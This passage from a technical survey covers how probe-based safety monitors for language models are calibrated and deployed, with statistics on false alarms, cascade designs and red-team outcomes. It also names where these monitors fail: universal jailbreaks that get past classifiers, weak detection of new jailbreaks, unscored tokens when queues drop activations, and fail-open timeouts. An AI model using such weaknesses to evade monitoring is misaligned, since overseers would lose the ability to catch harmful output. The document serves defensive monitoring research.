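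Real token scores aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and smoothing makes their scores more alike, so threshold crossings tend to cluster. If scores came in runs of 20 identical values, a 1,000-token response would amount to 50 separate checks, and its false alarm rate would be 0.5%. Without knowing the correlation, a developer can say only that the rate is between 0.01% (if all tokens cross together or not at all) and 10% (the sum of the token probabilities). That range is too wide to be useful, so developers have to measure false alarms on whole responses.

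The effect of length also appears in real detectors. *TRACE* compares its detector with another streaming detector, Kelp, after sorting safe responses into five equal groups by length. On one dataset, S-Eval, most of the false alarms from both detectors were in the longest group, which a single average rate would not show.

### Calibrating on each response's highest score

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold with conformal risk control, a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Schirmer and colleagues use scores that measure safety, so their alarm goes off when a score falls too low. For a score that measures harm, the procedure is:

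1. Collect $n$ harmless responses as a calibration set, keeping them out of training.
2. Score every token of each response and record the highest score.
3. For a candidate threshold $\lambda$, give each response a loss of 1 if its highest score reaches $\lambda$, and 0 otherwise. The average loss $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the false alarm rate on the calibration set.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the condition below, where $\epsilon$ is the target false alarm rate.

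$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

If the threshold flags $k$ calibration responses, the condition simplifies to $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \epsilon$. With 199 responses and a 5% target, $k+1$ can be at most 10, so the threshold may flag at most nine responses. The developer sets the threshold just above the tenth-highest of the 199 recorded scores.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the next response, which the developer hasn't seen yet. The method assumes that this response and the calibration responses are exchangeable, which *MultiRisk* (2025) explains informally as being equally likely to come in any order. The new response's highest score is then equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

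Correlation between tokens doesn't affect this argument, because each response contributes only one number. Responses can be any length, as long as the mix of lengths in deployment is the same as in the calibration set.

Strict targets require many more harmless responses. For a 0.1% target, $(k+1)/(n+1)$ must be at most 0.001, which requires at least 999 responses even if none are flagged. With only 500, the condition would always fail, and the method would turn the alarm off entirely.

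Labelling errors also matter more at this level. If one of the 999 responses is actually harmful, the threshold has to be above its highest score too. The monitor will then miss every harmful response that scores no higher than the mislabelled one.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed harmful responses. Schirmer and colleagues also apply the procedure to harmful calibration responses, choosing the highest threshold that keeps the share of missed ones below a target. A single threshold can meet both targets only if the scores separate harmful from harmless responses well enough.

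### Protecting against an unlucky calibration set

The 5% false alarm rate in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The threshold from any particular set of 199 may have a higher or lower true rate, typically by about 1.5 percentage points. The true rate exceeds 5% for about 46% of calibration sets.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) provides a stricter version. The developer picks a confidence level, such as 90%, computes an upper confidence bound on the true false alarm rate at each threshold, and chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. With a 90% confidence level, the true rate is within the target for at least 90% of calibration sets.

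The binomial distribution can provide the bound. If the true false alarm rate were 5%, a fixed threshold would flag five or fewer of 199 harmless responses with probability 6.4%, and six or fewer with probability 12.7%. Ruling out a rate of 5% or more at 90% confidence requires a probability below 10%, so the threshold may flag at most five responses.

Schirmer and colleagues use the looser Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which allows only four. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound when the loss is always 0 or 1, as it is here.

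| Guarantee | Most flags allowed among 199, 5% target | Fewest responses needed, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| On average | 9 | 999 |
| 90% confidence, exact binomial | 5 | 2,302 |
| 90% confidence, Hoeffding-Bentkus | 4 | 2,302 |

Allowing fewer flags requires a higher threshold, which makes the monitor miss more harmful responses. Collecting more harmless responses to measure the flag rate reduces these misses, because the confidence bound moves closer to the measured rate.

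### Accumulating evidence with a density ratio

A threshold on the highest score uses only one token's score, although several moderately high scores may be stronger evidence of harm than one very high score. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, designed a test that accumulates evidence from the whole sequence. They apply it to agents, which are language models that carry out a task in a series of actions, and use it to detect runs that will fail. For a harm monitor, the test would track how much more probable the scores so far are in a harmful response than in a harmless one:

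$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}{p_{\text{harmless}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}$$

The ratio starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target false alarm rate. For a 5% target, the alarm level is 20.

Suppose each token independently scores high with probability 0.4 in harmful responses and 0.1 in harmless ones, and otherwise scores low. Each high score multiplies the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

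| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | High | High | Low | High |
| Ratio | 4 | 16 | 10.7 | 42.7 |

The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth token. Unlike a running maximum, the ratio can fall again when evidence points the other way.

In a harmless response, the next factor is 4 with probability 0.1 and 0.67 with probability 0.9, so its average is $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Mathematicians call this a martingale. By Ville's inequality, if the gambler can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

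This limit applies to the whole game, however long it lasts, so the monitor can check after every token without adjusting for the number of checks. When an ordinary significance test is repeated at every token, its false positive rate can grow with each check. For this reason, *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) uses Ville's inequality to look for hidden statistical marks in text as a model generates it.

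When the response is harmful, the logarithm of the density ratio also grows faster, on average, than that of any other process with the same protection. In theory, this makes the ratio a good choice for early detection.

### Why correlated tokens are allowed

The guarantee doesn't require independent tokens, provided that the ratio uses the full history of scores. Each new score changes the ratio by the factor

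$$\frac{M_t}{M_{t-1}} = \frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}{p_{\text{harmless}}(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}$$

To average this factor over harmless responses with the same history, we multiply it by the denominator and sum over the possible values of $s_t$. The denominator cancels, leaving the numerator's probabilities, which sum to 1. The average is therefore 1, so the bet is still fair however strongly the new score depends on earlier ones.

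A monitor that wrongly treats the tokens as independent loses this protection. Suppose scores now come in runs of three identical values. One high run multiplies such a monitor's ratio by $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$, which is above the threshold of 20. A harmless response has a 10% chance of starting with a high run, so the false alarm rate is already twice the target after three tokens. With the correct conditional probabilities, the second and third scores in each run have a factor of 1, because the first score determines them in both kinds of response.

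### The cost of estimating the densities

In practice, nobody knows the two densities. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio by training a classifier at each step to predict, from all the scores so far, whether the run will succeed. If the classifier gives a probability of success $\hat g_t$, and a share $\hat\pi$ of the training runs succeeded, the estimated ratio is

$$\hat M_t = \frac{1 - \hat g_t}{\hat g_t} \cdot \frac{\hat\pi}{1 - \hat\pi}$$

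For example, if 80% of runs succeed and the classifier now gives a 50% chance of success, the estimate is $1 \times 4 = 4$.

Sadhuka and colleagues study runs made up of actions or reasoning steps, so training a separate classifier for each step is practical. A monitor that checks every token would need 1,000 classifiers for a 1,000-token response, and the last would take 1,000 inputs. There may also be few training responses long enough to train the later classifiers. Sadhuka and colleagues use the last classifier they can train for all the steps after it.

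Estimation errors also mean that Ville's inequality no longer guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate, because the estimated ratio may grow on average even in successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a variant that uses $1/\alpha$ as the alarm level until the last step, where it lowers the level by a random factor. Its false alarm rate exceeded the target on four of six datasets, in one case only slightly (41% against a target of 40%).

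*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports a similar problem with a related test that decides when a model has written enough to answer a question. The test stopped too early in 12.4% of cases, above its 10% target. Deliberately overestimating the uncertainty reduced this to 8.3%.

In its recommended form, E-valuator therefore sets the alarm level from data instead of using $1/\alpha$. It records the highest estimated ratio in each of a separate set of successful runs and applies the exact binomial method described above to those values. The false alarm guarantee then comes from calibration rather than from Ville's inequality, so badly estimated densities can make the test less sensitive but don't invalidate the guarantee. However, the developer has to divide the labelled data between training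 the classifiers and setting the alarm level.

Accurate probabilities alone would not solve the problem. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example where 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% have a 50% chance. Flagging every run with a chance below 1% would produce a false alarm rate of about 50%, not the 1% that the threshold might suggest, because the larger group contains about half of all successful runs.

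### Comparing false alarms, power and delay

Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors that used the same scores and calibration data. Two applied a threshold directly to the score, one with the average guarantee and one with the high-probability guarantee. The other two were versions of E-valuator, one with an alarm level of $1/\alpha$ and one with a calibrated level.

For mathematics problems, a separate model scored each reasoning step in answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. For harmful text, Llama Guard scored each turn of Anthropic's red-team conversations, and the smallest of Li and colleagues' streaming content monitors scored each token of FineHarm responses.

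False alarm rates stayed within the guaranteed limits, except on Mistral's answers, where E-valuator with a level of $1/\alpha$ exceeded its targets of 5% and 10%.

Power is the share of wrong or harmful responses that a monitor flags. On the mathematics problems, the calibrated version of E-valuator and the high-probability threshold had similar power. The calibrated E-valuator had the highest power on the red-team conversations, while the two simple thresholds had the highest power on FineHarm, close to 1. The quality of the scores mattered more than the statistical method. FineHarm's monitor was trained for that dataset, but Llama Guard was not trained for the red-team conversations, where power stayed below 0.8.

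The simple thresholds raised alarms earlier. On the mathematics problems, they flagged wrong answers about halfway through, on average, while both versions of E-valuator took much longer. Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite in their own test on mathematics problems. With a target of 30%, E-valuator detected failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while every alternative took at least 6.8. One alternative was a raw-score threshold with a high-probability guarantee, which is almost the same method as Schirmer and colleagues' stricter threshold.

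The two studies used different models and scores, which could explain the disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues' measure of delay may also contribute, because it averages over only the responses that a monitor correctly flags. Suppose one monitor catches 50 harmful responses, each 30% of the way through, and another catches the same 50 at the same points, plus 30 more at 90%. The second monitor's average delay is 52.5%, so it looks slower even though it catches the shared 50 just as early. Neither study therefore shows which method would interrupt harm sooner.

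None of these scores came from activation probes. Schirmer and colleagues tested one signal from inside the generating model, the lowest token log-probability in each reasoning step. On Mistral's mathematics answers with a target of about 30%, its power was around 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 for the separate judge model. This doesn't show how a probe would perform, because a probe is trained on labelled examples, while a token's probability mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. The false alarm guarantee also applies to a probe's scores, because it doesn't depend on where the scores come from, but power and delay have to be measured again for each probe.

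### Calibrating at one temperature and serving at another

The calibration guarantees depend on exchangeability, which a change in decoding settings can break. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested this with a related method that selects a set of answer options meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The tests covered eight small language models, four temperatures and three levels of numerical precision.

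For models served at temperature 0.5 with 4-bit weights, the sets included the right answer to MMLU-Pro questions 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used the other eleven combinations of settings, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%. The effect varied widely between models and datasets. Some mismatches had little effect, and others made the sets include the right answer more often than intended.

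This is only indirect evidence about probes, because Doula and Mühlhäuser computed their scores from the model's answer probabilities. Temperature changes those probabilities directly, but it affects a probe's scores only through the sampled text.

Operators usually know the temperature of each request, so they can calibrate a separate threshold for each supported setting. If the temperature isn't available to the monitor, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting and using the most cautious threshold. For example, if a harm monitor's thresholds at three temperatures were 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96, the operator would use 0.96 throughout. This keeps false alarms within the target at all three temperatures, but misses more harm at the two where a lower threshold would have been enough.

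Reweighting old calibration data could also work in principle. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it restores the guarantee if the ratio of each example's new probability to its old one is known and bounded. When the temperature changes, this is the same ratio of path probabilities that becomes unreliable for long responses, so collecting new calibration responses is safer.

### Changes in length and in the source of prompts

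A change in the mix of response lengths can break the guarantee even if the decoding rule stays the same. Suppose 90% of harmless calibration responses have 500 tokens and 10% have 5,000. Suppose tokens are independent and the threshold gives each one a false alarm probability of 0.000057.

| Share of long responses | Short responses flagged | Long responses flagged | Overall false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
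| 10% | 2.8% | 24.8% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 24.8% | 13.8% |

The 5% target holds for the original mix, although users who ask for long responses already have a false alarm rate of 25%. If a new feature makes half the responses long, the overall rate rises to 13.8% with the same monitor. Calibrating separately for products with different typical lengths would help in both cases. For future work, Schirmer and colleagues suggest a different threshold at each step, which could also spread false alarms more evenly over a response.

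*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists other ways to lose exchangeability. A developer may calibrate on benchmark questions selected for difficulty, or update the model after calibration. An attacker may also choose queries after seeing the calibration data. Recalibrating on new responses fixes the problem caused by a model update, but attackers can adapt to the new threshold. Such attacks matter most for a guarantee on missed harm, because attackers are trying to cause those misses.

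### Regenerated replies

Many services let users regenerate a reply, which affects the monitor both during calibration and in use. Suppose a developer builds a calibration set from ten replies to each of 20 prompts. With 200 responses and a 5% target, the formula allows nine flags. But replies to the same prompt tend to have similar scores. If all ten replies to a prompt always get the same verdict, the set contains no more information than 20 responses, for which the formula allows no flags. Using one randomly chosen reply per prompt avoids this problem.

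The guarantee applies to each reply separately, but a user may request several. If each reply has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across ten independent replies is about 40%.

Users are also more likely to regenerate a reply after the monitor blocks it, so prompts that often cause false alarms produce more replies than other prompts. Suppose 95% of harmless prompts have a false alarm rate of 1% and the other 5% have a rate of 81%, for an average of 5%. If users regenerate every blocked reply until one gets through, prompts in the second group average 5.3 replies each, and the share of all harmless replies that raise an alarm is 18% instead of 5%.

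To limit false alarms per request, an operator can calibrate on requests instead of replies. For each harmless request, it would record the highest token score across all the replies the user generated, then choose the threshold from those maxima. The calibration data would have to reflect how users regenerate replies while the monitor is running, because the threshold affects which replies the monitor blocks and therefore how often users try again.

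## Results from monitors in live systems

In the live systems that developers have described, an alarm from a probe usually sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of ending the response. The classifier clears most of what it receives. Developers can therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms that users never notice.

### Cheap monitors in 2025

Anthropic's live monitor developed from the 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who wanted to detect requests for help with biological weapons without running a second language model on all traffic. Their monitors read only the prompt, partly because prompts make up most of the tokens that a service processes. The researchers trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

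The researchers tested three linear probes. One averaged the activations over the prompt. Another was trained the same way, but smoothed the token scores with a moving average and took the highest value. The third used the activations at a single position, after an appended question about whether the prompt was harmful. The averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the largest model. The other two probes performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the largest model. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked better than the probes, about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much.

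The study also put cheap monitors in front of the largest model. If the first stage costs $C_1$ per prompt, the second costs $C_2$, and the first stage passes on a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the largest model and passes 5% of prompts on to it, the two together use 5.1% of the compute needed to run the largest model on every prompt. The best pairings cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. These compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the models' architectures confidential.

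Nobody had yet tried to evade the probes. The red-teamers who wrote the attacks in the test set had faced other classifiers on other models. The researchers warned that probes might perform worse against attackers who target them directly, since probes depend on the model under attack. They also warned that a prompt the first stage fails to flag never reaches the second.

### Anthropic's production cascade

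The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads responses as well as prompts. Cunningham and colleagues built it to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, trained with the weighted loss and smoothing described earlier, scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

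$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe's logit is 3 and the system refuses when the final logit is above 0. A classifier logit of −5 gives a final logit of −0.6, so the response continues. A classifier logit of −2 gives 0.75, so the system refuses, even though the classifier alone would have let the response through.

Keeping the probe's logit in the final decision makes sense because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than another fine-tuned language model's scores did, and the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than either alone. The researchers used the test data to choose the best weights for combining them, which can overstate the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well.

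The system ran in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, which cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

The escalation rate also explains the reduction in compute. An earlier cascade from the same team ran a small classifier on all traffic and a larger one, which uses three times as much compute, on about 10% of it. This takes $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. A probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic lowers this to 0.055. That is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's compute, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

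### What shadow deployment can show

In a shadow deployment, the monitor scores real traffic without affecting what users receive. This is a good way to measure the flag rate and the load on the second classifier, because test sets seldom resemble real traffic. The flag rate also puts an upper bound on the false alarm rate. If almost all traffic is harmless, the monitor flagged at most about 0.05% of harmless exchanges, even if every flag was wrong.

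Cunningham and colleagues report no labels for this traffic, so their results don't show how many flags were right. Anthropic's announcement of the system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, still gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is correct only if nearly all the flags were false alarms. These figures also don't measure how much harm the monitor missed. If one exchange in a million were harmful, a monitor that missed every one would have almost the same flag rate as one that caught them all.

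Users can't react to a monitor's verdicts if they never see them. Once the monitor starts blocking replies, regenerated replies can change the flag rate, and attackers start looking for ways around the monitor.

A flag rate also covers only the traffic that passes through the monitor. Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's own report. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

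### Attaching the figures to the right system

The published figures describe four successive systems, and only the last contains a probe.

| System | Model guarded in red-teaming | Relative computation | Production traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
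| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The conference and preprint versions of the paper use "production-grade" for different main systems. For the system in the third row, Cunningham and colleagues report in the conference abstract a 5.4-fold saving over the single exchange classifier, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 red-team queries. The preprint's roughly 40-fold saving, 0.05% flag rate and 1,700 hours of red-teaming are for the system in the fourth row.

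The computation column is relative to the first system, so 3.5 doesn't mean 3.5% of the guarded model's own computation. Anthropic estimates that the probe cascade would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The probe cascade uses by far the least compute of the four, but two of the others had lower refusal rates. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals relative to the 0.38% published for its original 2025 system. The drop is about 32% relative to the 0.073% in the first row, which comes from the researchers' own later version of that design.

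### Results from red-teaming

To test resistance to attack, Anthropic paid people to find a strategy that would get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. A strategy counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants made about 198,000 attempts against the probe cascade over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No strategy reached that level of detail on all eight questions.

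One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, the lowest of the four systems, but a single discovery is weak evidence for a ranking. If the probe cascade were exactly as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, the expected number of discoveries would be 1.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be 48%, assuming that discoveries are independent. Even at the first system's much higher rate, that chance would be about 12%. The results are consistent with the probe cascade being at least as robust as its predecessors, but they can't establish that it is more robust.

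The campaigns also differed. Before testing the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. A system that resists one group of attackers may still fail against another. Experts outside the bounty programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks (strategies that work on most questions in a domain) for the two-classifier cascade.

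The red-teaming tested the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the probe's contribution. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. This may be true, but testing it directly would require red-teaming a system guarded only by the probe.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues studied probes that detect requests for cyberattack help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main difficulty was long prompts, where attention pooling can fail because the many harmless tokens together outweigh a harmful one. Suppose one harmful token gets a raw weight of $e^8$, about 2,981, and every other token gets a weight of 1. The harmful token has 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of a million.

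Their new designs avoid this dilution by taking a maximum. MultiMax uses several scoring vectors, takes each vector's highest token score, and adds these scores together. The probe they selected for further tests computes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. After trying about 2,500 designs, it independently produced probes resembling MultiMax. The best designs from people and from AlphaEvolve performed too similarly to rank.

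The next table compares the selected probe with an averaging linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a written instruction to classify each prompt. It leaves out the long prompts; the probes' results on those appeared earlier. The researchers chose thresholds on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack.

| Test prompts | Error counted | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
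|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | Flagged | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by a model | Missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

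No detector was best on every kind of prompt. The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but about twice as many new ones, so a developer who tested only on known jailbreaks would have overestimated the probe. In the paper's main results, Flash had the lowest overall weighted error, at 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.50% for a variant of it. These results conflict with the paper's statement elsewhere that the variant outperformed all the language models.

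Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade's weighted error was lower than that of either detector. The researchers also report beating Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide, and those of most settings overlap. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, the one in the Gemini tests can classify a prompt as harmful based on a high probe score alone.

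All these results come from prepared test sets. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes in Google's live products, but they do not publish a flag rate from live traffic. The probes read only the prompt, and the researchers did not study whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

### Disclosures from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a monitor that can interrupt a response while the model is writing it. The monitor covers Sol and Terra, the two larger models of the GPT-5.6 family, in higher-risk uses related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the model's activations suggest that it may be about to write something harmful, the server stops streaming text to the user, and a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the server blocks the response. Otherwise, the text resumes, so a false alarm delays the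 response instead of blocking it. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model.

On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's layered monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. These are true positive rates for the whole system, including a reasoning model that makes the final decision, so they don't measure how well the activation classifiers work on their own. OpenAI doesn't give a matching false alarm rate. In separate tests of the safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Its testers could see details that a real attacker could not, including the safety model's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

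Two other accounts give less detail and don't include error rates. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic protects Claude Opus 5 against cyber misuse with the same arrangement, a probe on all traffic followed by a trained language-model classifier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes OpenAI using activation classifiers and automated investigators to monitor its models' reasoning and tool use.

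### Running a probe inline or asynchronously

A live probe has to run inside the program that serves the model, either inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs as part of each generation step, and the server waits for its result before continuing. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue while the model keeps generating. This adds little or no delay, but the server may send text before the result arrives. At 50 tokens per second, a result that takes 0.2 seconds arrives about ten tokens late. The operator can hold back text until the probe has checked it, but this reintroduces the delay.

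*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library from the company Wrynx that supports both methods. With the research library Hugging Face Transformers, which Undercurrent runs one response at a time, an inline probe can stop the response before the next token. But vLLM, a serving program that handles many requests in one batch, schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token appears after the alarm, and a few more may appear under heavy load. If the server waits for a slow probe on one request, every other request in the batch waits too.

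To limit such waits, an operator can set a timeout and choose what the server does when the probe misses it. The server can continue without a verdict (failing open) or stop the response (failing closed). Khatri recommends failing closed when unchecked output would be worse than a response cut short. After five timeouts or errors in a row, the library logs a warning and returns the probe to the default mode, which has no time limit. Operators need to watch for these warnings because the switch can change how the server behaves.

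Khatri measured the overhead in a small test, with GPT-2 generating text greedily on a laptop processor. Eight inline neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of a 47-millisecond generation step. In every test with normal probes, generation speed was within 7% of the speed without probes, which is about as much as it varied between runs. Graphics processors generate tokens much faster, so the same 1.28 milliseconds would be a larger share of each step, such as nearly 13% of a 10-millisecond step. Khatri reports no overhead measurements on graphics processors, so the Iris Cyber Probe tests described at the start are better evidence for a busy service.

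Khatri also tested an asynchronous probe that was too slow to keep up. It needed 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as a generation step, and its queue held only four activations.

| When the queue is full | Activations scored, of 1,008 | Median time to the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 2.67 seconds |
| Discard the newest | 503 | 2.69 seconds |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 5.96 seconds |

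The median time without a probe was 2.96 seconds, so discarding activations kept responses fast but left about half of the tokens unscored. A monitor that looks for the highest token score could miss the one token that mattered. Which activations the queue discards also depends on timing, so two runs that produce identical text could get different verdicts. This adds to the verdict flips caused by sampling and rounding.

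Serving software can also give a monitor the wrong activations. In vLLM's version of Llama models, a layer passes on its latest update separately from the rest of the residual stream. A program that records only the first vector gets the update alone, and a probe trained on the full residual stream would give meaningless scores without any error message. Undercurrent adds the two vectors. Khatri checked this by comparing the activations recorded in vLLM and Transformers on tiny models, and found relative differences of at most 0.1%.

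### Probing under speculative decoding

Suppose that during speculative decoding the helper model drafts four tokens and the main model accepts only the first two. If a probe has already scored all four, with logits of −2, −1, 5 and 4, a running maximum would be 5 and could raise an alarm about text that the user will never receive. With a moving average or a stateful probe, the rejected tokens would also affect the scores of later tokens. The server has to score only accepted tokens, or restore the probe's earlier state after a rejection.

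In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang and colleagues do the former and also use the helper as part of the monitor. In many recent models, the helper is a single extra layer that predicts upcoming tokens from the main model's activations. After the main model has accepted some tokens, the method gives this layer one or more trained vectors in place of a next token. A linear classifier then reads the layer's output. The layer can attend to the whole text through its stored keys and values. The server discards the extra positions afterwards, so the monitor doesn't affect what the model writes.

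The tests covered four classification tasks and four models, and compared the method with MultiMax and with a small neural network that reads one position. The method matched or beat MultiMax in 8 of the 16 combinations of task and model. On Qwen3.5-27B, it used one trained vector to detect contradictions between a user's request and the system's instructions with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for MultiMax and 81.7% for the small network. For unsafe prompts, the method scored 76.2%, MultiMax 77.8% and the small network 75.0%. The method transferred better than MultiMax in one test on unsafe prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, where a version for Qwen3.5-9B reached 79.0% and MultiMax fell to 69.0%.

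These tests used prompts and completed reasoning, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so they don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm during a response. Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the amount of computation the method needs instead of a measured time. For a text of $n$ tokens and activations of $d$ numbers, one check with one trained vector takes on the order of $d^2 + nd$ operations. MultiMax takes about $100nd$, because it passes every token through a network of width 100. With $n = 2{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$, MultiMax takes about 33 times as many operations.

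The comparison changes if the monitor has to classify the text throughout a response. MultiMax can store its maxima and process only the new token, which takes about $100d$ operations. Speculative Probing has to attend to the whole text at every check, which takes about $6{,}100d$ operations at 2,000 tokens. Even if one check covered three new tokens, Speculative Probing would need roughly 20 times as many operations as MultiMax by this estimate. It therefore appears to need the least computation when used for occasional checks, such as one at the end of the prompt and another at the end of the response.

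### Temperature and repeated samples

None of these reports breaks down a monitor's results by temperature, top-k or top-p, or shows how often the result changes when the model answers the same prompt again. Anthropic's 0.05% is an average across all the settings in its traffic, which can hide large differences between them. For example, if 2% of traffic used a setting with a 1% flag rate, the rate for the other 98% would be about 0.03%, more than 30 times lower.

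The red-teaming results partly reflect random sampling, since participants could resend a prompt and count the best result. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the 198,000 attempts were repeats or how reliably the successful strategy worked. A strategy that works once in 20 tries could count as one vulnerability, the same as one that works every time.

A cascade should make some verdict flips matter less. Suppose the probe escalates at a logit of −1 and the system refuses above a final logit of 0. The probe scores −0.9 in one run and escalates, but scores −1.1 in another and doesn't. With weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, the difference affects the user only if the classifier's logit in the first run is above 1.1. Most escalated exchanges in Anthropic's traffic ended without a flag, so small changes near the probe's threshold probably seldom changed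 the outcome. Larger differences between two sampled responses can still change both scores.

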